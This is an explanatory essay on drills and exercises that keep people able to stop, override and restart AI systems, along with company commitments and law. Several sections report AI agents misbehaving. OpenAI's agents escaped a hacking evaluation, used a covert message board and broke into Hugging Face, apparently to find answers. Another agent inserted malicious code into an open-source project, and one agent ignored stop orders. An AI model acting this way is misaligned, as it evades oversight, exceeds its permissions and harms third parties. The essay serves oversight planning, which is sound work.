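# Drills and exercises that keep people able to stop, override and restart AI systems

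## What human authority over an AI system is, and why it must be practised

Human authority over an AI system is the power of particular people to decide what the system may continue to do. A bank may use a model to screen loan applications. A software firm may let AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks with real tools and accounts) change live code. Both need someone who can order the system to stop and have that order take effect. An authority holder is a named person, or that person's deputy, with the right to pause, override, shut down or restart such a system. An exercise is any planned rehearsal of a response to an invented event, whether people talk the response through or carry it out. Organisations hold exercises because people who have the right to stop a system, and a working switch to do it with, may still fail to stop it in time.

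### The powers

Human authority over an AI system consists of six powers. The most basic is seeing what the system does, through logs, alerts or a screen that somebody reads. The next is refusing an output, as when a loan officer rejects one recommendation and the model continues with the next application. Overriding means replacing the system's decision with a human one, or taking over the work by hand. Pausing means halting activity while keeping the work ready to resume. Shutting down means ending the activity altogether, which for an agent includes revoking its passwords and access. The last power is allowing a restart.

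Some powers over an AI system can do far more harm than others when used by mistake. Refusing a sound recommendation wastes a few minutes, but shutting down a system that a hospital depends on may hurt patients. An organisation can therefore reasonably let every reviewer refuse recommendations but only four people shut the system down.

Oversight research describes much the same range. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a paper on threats to oversight, lists people who monitor outputs, check their accuracy, ask for explanations, adapt outputs, intervene in malfunctions and take over manually. The list does not include restarting the system. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) finds that current legal provisions on stopping AI also almost entirely leave out how a system comes back. His example of a careful return is Anthropic, which withdrew two models in June 2026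 after a US export-control directive, then restored access in stages once it had trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence systems, calls for the same discipline at restart as at the stop, arguing that a process that is running again may be no better understood than before. Whoever has the authority to restart a system must judge whether the fault has gone, probably while everyone who relies on the system is asking for it back.

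### Right, means and ability

An organisation has to secure three things separately, though people often confuse them: the right to intervene in an AI system, the means and the ability. The right is the permission that a policy, contract or law gives a particular person to pause a particular system. The means is the control used to do it, such as a console, a credential or a network cut-off. Particular people have the ability at a particular time if they know that they may act and can recognise when to act, reach the control, use it correctly and check that it worked.

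Even where a switch exists, it can be unclear who has the right to use it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer presses the button when AI is embedded in software that a company has bought, but does not answer the question.

A person can have an undisputed right to stop an AI system and still not have the means within reach. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, typed orders to her own agent to stop deleting her email, but they had no effect. She knew what to do, but the control that worked was on another machine, her desktop computer. By the time she got to it and killed the process, the agent had deleted hundreds of messages (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

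In this invented case, only the ability is missing. An engineer working alone on the night shift at a company whose AI agents manage customer accounts sees them issuing refunds that nobody asked for. Company policy lets the on-call engineer pause the agents, and her console has a pause control, but she has never used it. She is not sure whether the policy covers her, whether a pause will corrupt half-finished payments, or what her manager will say if the refunds are part of a promotion. So she sends a message and waits for an answer.

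Perez describes a real case involving a much simpler machine. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone present had the right to press the marked stop button. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed it. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The riders were untrained passers-by, so we cannot conclude from this case that a drill would have saved him, but it counts heavily against the idea that a button and permission to use it are enough. Perez also describes the opposite mistake, pressing the button without good reason and throwing riders off their feet. People with authority over an AI system can make that mistake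 too.

Perez's larger study does not settle how often people have the right and the means to stop an AI system but are unable to act on them. He had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. He retained 1,213 of the incidents, and about 80% of those were coded as having no stop at all. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the analysis attributed the gap to legal authority or to technical capacity. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The analysis had no category for people who had both the right and the means and still hesitated, and incident reports probably seldom record hesitation anyway.

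Two other papers break the ability into smaller parts, which helps in deciding what an exercise should target. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides overseers' capability into five components: authority (meaning only access and permissions), skills, willingness (including tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility), a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination where several people share the job. It treats feasibility, meaning whether any available intervention would address the risk at that moment, as separate from all five. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, uses four conditions: power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (an overseer must not be exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job properly.

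Under the first scheme, the night-shift engineer has access and a fair idea of what is happening, but she lacks skill with the control and the willingness to use it. A rehearsal could plausibly help with both. It could do little for an engineer who has been awake for twenty hours, which is a scheduling problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

Someone who once knew how to intervene can lose the ability. The classic explanation concerns chemical plants and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can add to the problems of its human operator.

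She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator does the rest, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. As the automation improves, operators take over less often and so get less practice.

Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve quickly what they use often, and because such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment. Those who ran a process by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to develop this feel. An operator summoned by an alarm has not had that time and must act quickly on very little information.

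Watching the machine does not make up for this. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it is usually right, is a related problem. Operators are also called on to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a point when they have less. The most successful automated systems rarely need human intervention and so may need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony.

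She suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, the employer had to provide a simulator. A crude simulator would teach the basic behaviour of the plant, but operators would need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

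She also saw limits to what practice can do. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Similarly, when an AI agent can finish a harmful action before an alert reaches anyone, drills cannot make people fast enough to stop it, so the organisation needs to set automatic limits beforehand.

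Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, not an experiment, and not all of it applies to AI. Her point about manual skill concerned fine timing, which pressing a pause control does not require. Her point about knowledge applies rather well, because an authority holder has to work out what is wrong, what else depends on the system and what a stop will break. AI may be the harder case in one respect. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. An executive who has the power to shut down a model but has never operated it already lacks them.

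*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which extends Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures, criticises the habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variation. Bainbridge had similarly noted that written procedures cannot cover every case, so it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. An exercise that rewards people only for following the script would repeat that mistake.

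### The ladder of exercises

Emergency managers have long rehearsed rare events and have a settled vocabulary for doing so. The standard American account is *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the doctrine of FEMA, the federal emergency-management agency. WaterISAC, a security-information body for the water sector, noted when the current edition appeared that it is meant for private firms as well as governments. The older *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards institute NIST as SP 800-84, covers computer systems. It sets out how long exercises take and how far ahead to plan them.

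FEMA divides exercises into those in which people talk and those in which people act. The table presents five types as a progression. It leaves out two of FEMA's discussion types, the workshop, in which a group writes a plan, and the game, in which players make decisions under set rules and explore the consequences. The durations and planning times come from Grance and colleagues. The AI examples are illustrations and do not come from FEMA.

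| Exercise | What people do | What it costs | What it can show | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans and authorities | Little: speakers and an audience | Whether people have a common picture of the rules | Engineers and lawyers explain who may pause the agents |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss, with a facilitator, what they would do as a scenario unfolds | Two to eight hours; one to three months of planning | Gaps in the plan and confusion about roles | Executives decide whether to shut down a customer-service model |
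| Drill | Carry out a single function | One team's time, plus a settled procedure to practise | Whether the procedure works, measured against a set standard | The on-call engineer pauses a test agent against the clock |
| Functional exercise | Do their real jobs in real time in a simulated setting | Several hours to several days; three to six months of planning | Whether several teams can work together under pressure | Security, engineering and management handle a simulated rogue agent |
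| Full-scale exercise | Respond with real people and equipment, often across organisations | The most of any type | Whether the whole response holds together | A company, its cloud provider and a customer stop and restore a service |

More complex exercises need more staff. In the NIST guide, a tabletop exercise needs a facilitator and a note-taker, while a functional exercise needs a director, controllers who feed in events, data collectors who observe, and people who play the outside parties. Even the simpler exercises take up senior staff's time, which an organisation can easily waste. Hurley, a reporter for the trade publication IT Brew, quotes a security researcher on companies that hold a tabletop exercise because they heard it was a good idea and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

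An inexpensive exercise can also give people false confidence. Nobody touches equipment in a tabletop exercise, so the night-shift engineer might correctly answer that she would pause the agents without discovering that her credential has expired. A drill would reveal the expired credential. But FEMA describes drills as narrowly focused and testing performance in isolation, so a drill can confirm that the pause works without showing that anyone would decide to use it at three in the morning.

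Grance and colleagues advise organisations to train people first, then hold a tabletop exercise, then a functional one. They recommend that senior managers and operational staff do their first tabletop exercises separately and later ones together. FEMA also wants exercises to grow more complex over the years, though not always by moving up one type at a time. For an AI system, the order depends on what is missing. A company that cannot say who may pause its agents has nothing to drill yet. If the procedure has been in writing for a year and nobody has tried it, another discussion will add little.

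### Exercises and their neighbours

Companies that build or buy AI already do a lot of testing, most of which examines the model. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave or break its safeguards. In a model evaluation, testers measure what a model can do or tends to do. An exercise examines the people and the organisation around the model. An evaluation might show that a model reliably obeys a stop command, but not whether anyone on duty would send one. Evaluations also need people ready to stop them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

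Classroom training is closer to an exercise, but Grance and colleagues still distinguish the two. For them, training tells people their roles and teaches them the skills they need, while an exercise tests the plan and the people in a simulated emergency. Suitable practice is needed as well because, according to Bainbridge, people who are taught this kind of knowledge only as theory will probably not understand or remember much of it.

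The distinction between an exercise and a technical test is harder to maintain. Grance and colleagues reserve "test" for checks on equipment, such as cutting the power to a system, and they keep exercises out of the operational environment. A live drill, in which people carry out the real procedure on a running or test system, can blur this distinction because it checks both the switch and the person. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, which also blurs the distinction and checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and ceased all activity. If such a drill fails, the organisation has to find out whether the control or the person failed, since a broken control needs an engineer and a hesitant authority holder needs more practice.

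## What AI companies have promised and what rules require

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require organisations to practise stopping an AI system. Any check on whether AI companies hold such exercises therefore has to start with the companies' own promises, which have changed. In 2023 OpenAI planned a safety drill at least once a year, but by 2025 it had made drills a lower priority. Anthropic promised exercises but set no timetable. In October 2026 US agencies recommended drills but did not require them.

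### OpenAI's yearly safety drill

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track dangerous abilities in its models and decide whether to keep developing them or release them. It covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. A new Preparedness team would manage "safety drills", and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company, would call for them "at a recommended minimum yearly basis".

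OpenAI reasoned that an emergency might develop quickly, and that drills would let it work out default responses to foreseeable scenarios and build "muscle memory" for them. It also wanted to find out how those responses would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture, which is an ambitious aim. For example, evaluators might report a dangerous capability the evening before a launch that the sales team has promised to customers. An exercise would at least give the people who could delay the launch some experience of that argument.

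The commitment was otherwise loose. OpenAI did not say what a drill would consist of, who would take part or what would count as failing. The Safety Advisory Group could only recommend a drill. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, which the board could overrule. Independent auditors were to check the company's model evaluations, but they had no stated role in drills.

The framework's two worked examples suggest that OpenAI was thinking mainly of decisions by senior people. In one, staff forecast that a model will reach the highest risk level for cybersecurity within six months, which leaves ample time to meet and decide, and the company stops developing it until protections are in place. Neither example involves a shutdown, although elsewhere in the framework OpenAI considered a model that could copy itself and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

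### The change in 2025

OpenAI's written commitment to a yearly safety drill lasted sixteen months. The tenth entry in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins "Deprioritize safety drills". The company said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they worked.

Continuous testing keeps up with new models better than a yearly drill does. OpenAI noted in the same document that it was releasing better models more often than ever, so people in a yearly drill might rehearse their response to a system that the company had already replaced. But red-teaming cannot show whether the chair of the Safety Advisory Group can reach the chief executive on a Sunday, and OpenAI may still depend on that. The 2025 framework dropped the schedule for drills but kept a fast track for rapidly developing risks, under which the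 chair should coordinate with the company's leaders on an immediate response.

An appendix of illustrative safeguards still includes some ways of testing people. Where OpenAI relies on oversight to contain a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), it might use studies to show that people with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. A live drill measures nearly the same thing. The appendix also suggests looking at how quickly human monitoring teams respond, and how long the company takes to close a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals). OpenAI offered these as possibilities and did not commit to any. If it has done such studies, outsiders would learn more from the results than from the news that a drill took place.

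OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, describes an incident response plan but no drills or other exercises. The plan starts with a warning, which may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge how severe the incident is and notify the right teams, who contain it and look for its root cause. Afterwards OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed".

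The framework's definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut down a model reliably, so the lack of any rehearsal is a conspicuous gap. OpenAI promises to assess at least once every twelve months whether the framework is adequate, but it does not say that this will involve trying out the response plan. A review of the document alone could miss, for instance, outdated phone numbers in the plan.

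### Anthropic's incident scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a shorter promise: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." Anthropic gave three examples of such scenarios:

- pausing training because a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy demands stronger protections
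- responding to a security incident that involves model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- responding to a severe jailbreak or vulnerability in a deployed model, if necessary by restricting access to it

Exercises on stolen weights, restricted access and paused training would test different people. Security staff would lead the response to stolen weights, while restricting access would mean cutting off paying customers. Pausing a training run would delay research, and Anthropic said it would let its staff know that such pauses were possible. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, were involved in decisions on training and deployment, so both are obvious participants for an exercise.

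None of the examples involves an agent acting against its instructions. Anthropic did not present the list as complete, and it may reflect what seemed likely in May 2025. The omission looked more serious in the summer of 2026, when several frontier AI companies said their models had escaped testing environments, according to The Vanguard USA, which cited the trade publication CyberScoop.

Anthropic also did not say how often it would hold its exercises, which makes the promise hard to check. It did set a three-month interval for its model evaluations, and Anthropic (2026) admits, on its web page of changes to the policy, that it once completed a round three days late. Nobody could find a similar lapse in the exercises, because they had no deadline. The 2025 policy did provide for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments. A reviewer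 might have confirmed that exercises took place, but the review would not necessarily have revealed how they went, because it was to cover procedure and not substantive outcomes.

That 2025 text is no longer in force. Anthropic replaced it with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. The company's notes on the new versions describe risk reports, safety roadmaps and external review, but do not mention exercises.

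### What the companies have disclosed

In October 2026 OpenAI told the news site Axios that it runs preparedness exercises, which suggests that some form of practice continued through the 2025 change or resumed after it. Anthropic declined to comment.

Neither company has published the results of its exercises, who took part or how often they happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's are tabletop exercises or live drills. Companies have a fair reason to keep some findings private, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker. Disclosing the type of exercise, its date and who took part seems less likely to help one. A company could say, for example, that it held a live drill in March with the on-call engineers and the chief executive.

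### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for defending civilian networks and infrastructure, published ten "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directed executive-branch agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. Elsewhere the term usually refers to a system far more capable than any human, but the agencies' use of it does not imply that such a system exists.

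The agencies also defined an "SI control incident". According to a legal summary in National Law Review, this occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's stated or implied policies, controls or security measures. These must be measures that limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

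Besides hacking, the definition of a control incident includes agents moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making financial transactions without authorisation. The refunds that the night-shift engineer noticed would probably count, unless somebody had told the agents to issue them.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators, who need to know whether the agent departed from its task or an outsider hijacked it. It is much less useful in the first few minutes to an authority holder, who can see that the agents are doing something wrong but not why. Exercise planners would do well to leave the cause open, so that participants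 practise stopping the agents before they know what went wrong.

The agencies' preparations for an incident include drills, severity scoring, channels for reporting problems, and independent external auditors. The summary in National Law Review gives no interval, format or pass mark for the drills. But several of the other practices depend on people acting correctly under pressure, and an organisation could build drills around those. The agencies want operators to be able to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. A failed monitor would make a good exercise, because the person with authority to stop the agents has to decide whether to do so when they may be behaving well.

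Other practices could conflict. Operators should automatically shut down affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials the agents used and rebuild compromised environments. They should also preserve model weights, logs and environments as far as an investigation requires. Rebuilding a machine too quickly may destroy the record of what the agent did to it, but waiting for a full copy may leave a backdoor open. Teams can work out the right order beforehand and practise it.

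The agencies address restarting, about which Perez found almost nothing in existing legal provisions. They want operators to start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and only after checking that the shutdown mechanisms and other controls work. They also recommend that people and AI systems test the controls before operators rely on them, but that AI systems take part only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

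CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, describes the main audience for the practices as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Organisations that deploy agents can also apply the practices, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic model would have to adapt them considerably.

All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that the document is not legal or compliance guidance. But the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, and expect its definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. If they are right, a company that had never held a drill might have to explain why in court. The prediction is early, and the lawyers' firm could earn fees by advising clients on the document, but voluntary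 standards have gained legal weight this way before.

The same lawyers advise companies to consider having a lawyer direct incident investigations and the writing of after-action reports, to protect both from disclosure in court. That is sensible advice for a company, but if companies treat exercise reports the same way, outsiders will learn even less from them.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response publication to AI and to set up a community of interest in which tabletop exercises could help identify gaps. The road map for this work sets no deadlines. It grew out of a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants also said isolating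 a single machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services. They also discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures. CISA had already held an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts in 2024, SecurityWeek reported.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating people's ability to stop an AI system. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A bank that uses a model to screen personal loan applications would therefore have to comply.

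Article 14 is mostly about the means of intervening in a high-risk system. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. These duties cover the right to intervene and at least some of the ability to do so.

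Neither article requires an exercise. A deployer could probably meet the training requirement with a course, and the Act does not require overseers to demonstrate their competence again at set intervals. A careful bank may still decide to hold drills, because records of successful ones would be good evidence of competence if a regulator asked for it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as credit and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

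Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories commit to a safety and security framework and to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. The incident commitment also covers corrective measures but does not include rehearsing a response.

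California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report such incidents to the state. In effect, developers must have a plan. OpenAI says its governance framework meets the baseline requirements of both SB 53 and the European code. The framework doesn't include an exercise, so OpenAI evidently reads neither as requiring one.

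SB 53 could still make an exercise compulsory for a company that promises one, because developers must comply with their own published frameworks and can face a civil penalty if they do not. A company that wrote "we will hold a live drill every quarter" into its framework, for example, would be legally required to hold those drills. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to leave them out.

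New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published safety frameworks and incident reports but no exercises. A bill before the US Senate would also focus on reporting. It would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

The table sets the promises, recommendations and laws side by side.

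| Source | Binding? | What people must exercise | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | No; a company policy, since replaced | Responses to fast-moving emergencies, in "safety drills" | At least yearly, as a recommendation |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No; a company policy | Nothing specific; OpenAI gave drills a lower priority | No interval |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Partly; it serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 | Nothing; it describes a response plan | No interval for exercises; yearly assessment of the framework |
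| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | No; a company policy, since replaced | Incident scenarios such as a training pause, a weights security incident or a severe jailbreak | No interval |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | No; voluntary | Incident response, through drills | No interval in the summary by National Law Review |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing; providers must make oversight and a safe stop possible | Not applicable |
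| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing; deployers must appoint competent, trained overseers with authority | Not applicable |
| EU Code of Practice | No; a voluntary way to meet duties that have applied since August 2025 | Nothing under its incident commitment; signatories track and report incidents | Not applicable |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Nothing, unless a developer's own framework promises it; developers must publish a plan | Not applicable |
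| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Nothing; developers must publish a framework and report incidents | Not applicable |

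## What to test, from the first warning to the confirmed stop

An organisation that holds exercises has to decide what counts as passing. Timing each step of the intervention is more useful than setting a single limit, such as stopping the agents within an hour, because the total time doesn't show how people spent it. If they spent forty minutes looking for a director's phone number, a faster switch would be a waste of money.

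### The steps of an intervention

Somebody has to notice a warning, interpret it and reach an authority holder, who decides what to do. Somebody then carries out the decision and confirms from independent records that it worked. The organisation informs those affected and, eventually, an authority holder allows a restart. One person may do several of these things, and staff may well inform outsiders while still working on the stop.

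For each step, the table gives a typical failure and one objective that an exercise could measure. The times are examples for a system that could do serious damage in under an hour.

| Step | Typical failure | Measurable objective |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alert sits unread among hundreds of others | A person opens a test alert within 10 minutes, at any hour |
| Interpret | Staff treat the behaviour as a known quirk | The responder assigns the correct severity level within 5 minutes, using written criteria |
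| Reach an authority holder | The phone number is out of date and the deputy is on leave | An authority holder answers within 10 minutes on a Sunday night |
| Decide | People wait for certainty, or for somebody more senior | The authority holder orders a stop or explicitly declines to within 5 minutes of hearing the facts |
| Carry out | The order reaches the main program but misses its helpers | Every agent on the list stops within 4 minutes of the order |
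| Confirm | Staff trust a message on the console | A second person establishes from access and network logs, within 8 minutes, that no agent is active |
| Inform those affected | A notice goes to an inbox that nobody reads | A named person at each affected organisation acknowledges a first notice within 24 hours |
| Allow restart | Staff repair the fault they found and switch the system back on | Before the restart, testers spend a day trying to cause the same harm by another route, and fail |

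Failing to notice a warning and misinterpreting it need different fixes. The organisation needs better paging if nobody reads an alert, and better criteria or training if somebody reads it and dismisses it. Sometimes every judgement is defensible and the result is still wrong. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security-training institute SANS, writes that the early probing in July's attack on Hugging Face produced only weak signals, each below the threshold for escalation. An exercise could reproduce this by sending the responder four weak signals over an hour and recording which one makes her raise the alarm.

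Confirming the stop should be a separate step because a stop can appear to work when it hasn't. The opinion piece on defence systems in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its power to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated some work, keeps issuing changes through another service. Operators therefore need records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, and the AI must not be able to alter those records. The piece also argues that the organisation should reduce the system's permissions when such evidence is missing. By that standard, a team fails an exercise if it can't tell at the end whether the agents have stopped.

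### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published timelines. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, apparently to look for the answers. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes, the agents' last recoverable action took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

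OpenAI had warnings long before that. According to the technical report it published in August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The agents had built the board on a server meant only to supply them with software. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and also found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

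On 27 June the alert reached people who could investigate it, and they found the right cause but misjudged its significance. They may have thought that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test was doing its job. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The qualification about hindsight is fair, since anyone who knows about the attack will find the June alert more alarming than the staff on duty did.

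Late on 4 July the software server failed under the agents' activity. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

This was a failed restart. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July, so a check of the old route might well have passed, but the agents found a different flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of agents communicating with one another, which no repair to the server would have addressed. For this reason, the restart objective in the table includes having testers look for another route. Eurasia Review's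 *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece on the American practices of October 2026, similarly says an organisation should show that its revised controls have survived a challenge comparable to the original failure.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

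OpenAI's table of events lists what the agents did during those hours, but not when a person opened the alert, when that person reached somebody who could order a stop, or when anyone decided to order one. We therefore can't tell which step caused the delay. The alert came shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so reaching people may have been part of the problem. A team that gets used to recording these times in exercises would probably also record them in a real incident, when the record is more useful.

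On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents and told Hugging Face. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI found one more saved version of a model from that family still handling a little traffic, and shut it down. The reported stop had been incomplete for six days. With an independent list of what was running, OpenAI might have found the leftover model sooner.

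The attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender's logs from an attacker's instructions. The team switched to a model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. A live drill with sample logs would reveal the refusals in advance.

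How a company classifies misbehaviour also affects who hears about it. In a separate episode, OpenAI's agents began writing to a public wiki in May, and a wiki moderator spotted the traffic in June and started deleting it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI later said it had classified the behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one. Security incidents call for an immediate response, while research findings can wait for the next publication. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours must trigger escalation, and to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return. Those definitions would give its exercises specific rules to test.

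### Three other interventions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, stopped an agent much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines (AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)).

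Nearly all the lost time came before the alert, because the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI says that general security monitoring caught the problem after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Meanwhile, the agent's code had reached one of the project's maintainers, who refused it. An exercise timed from the alert would give AISI an excellent result for the hour it took, but would miss its main weakness. Planners should start the clock at the first harmful action, even if no participant knows when that is.

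AISI also stopped more than it had to. It halted all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models before it knew how far the problem went. When it later reviewed 122 runs, it found out-of-scope actions in ten. Stopping broadly is easier for a research body, which mostly loses time, than for a bank, which would have to turn customers away. AISI does not mention rehearsing the response, so its speed is not evidence that exercises work.

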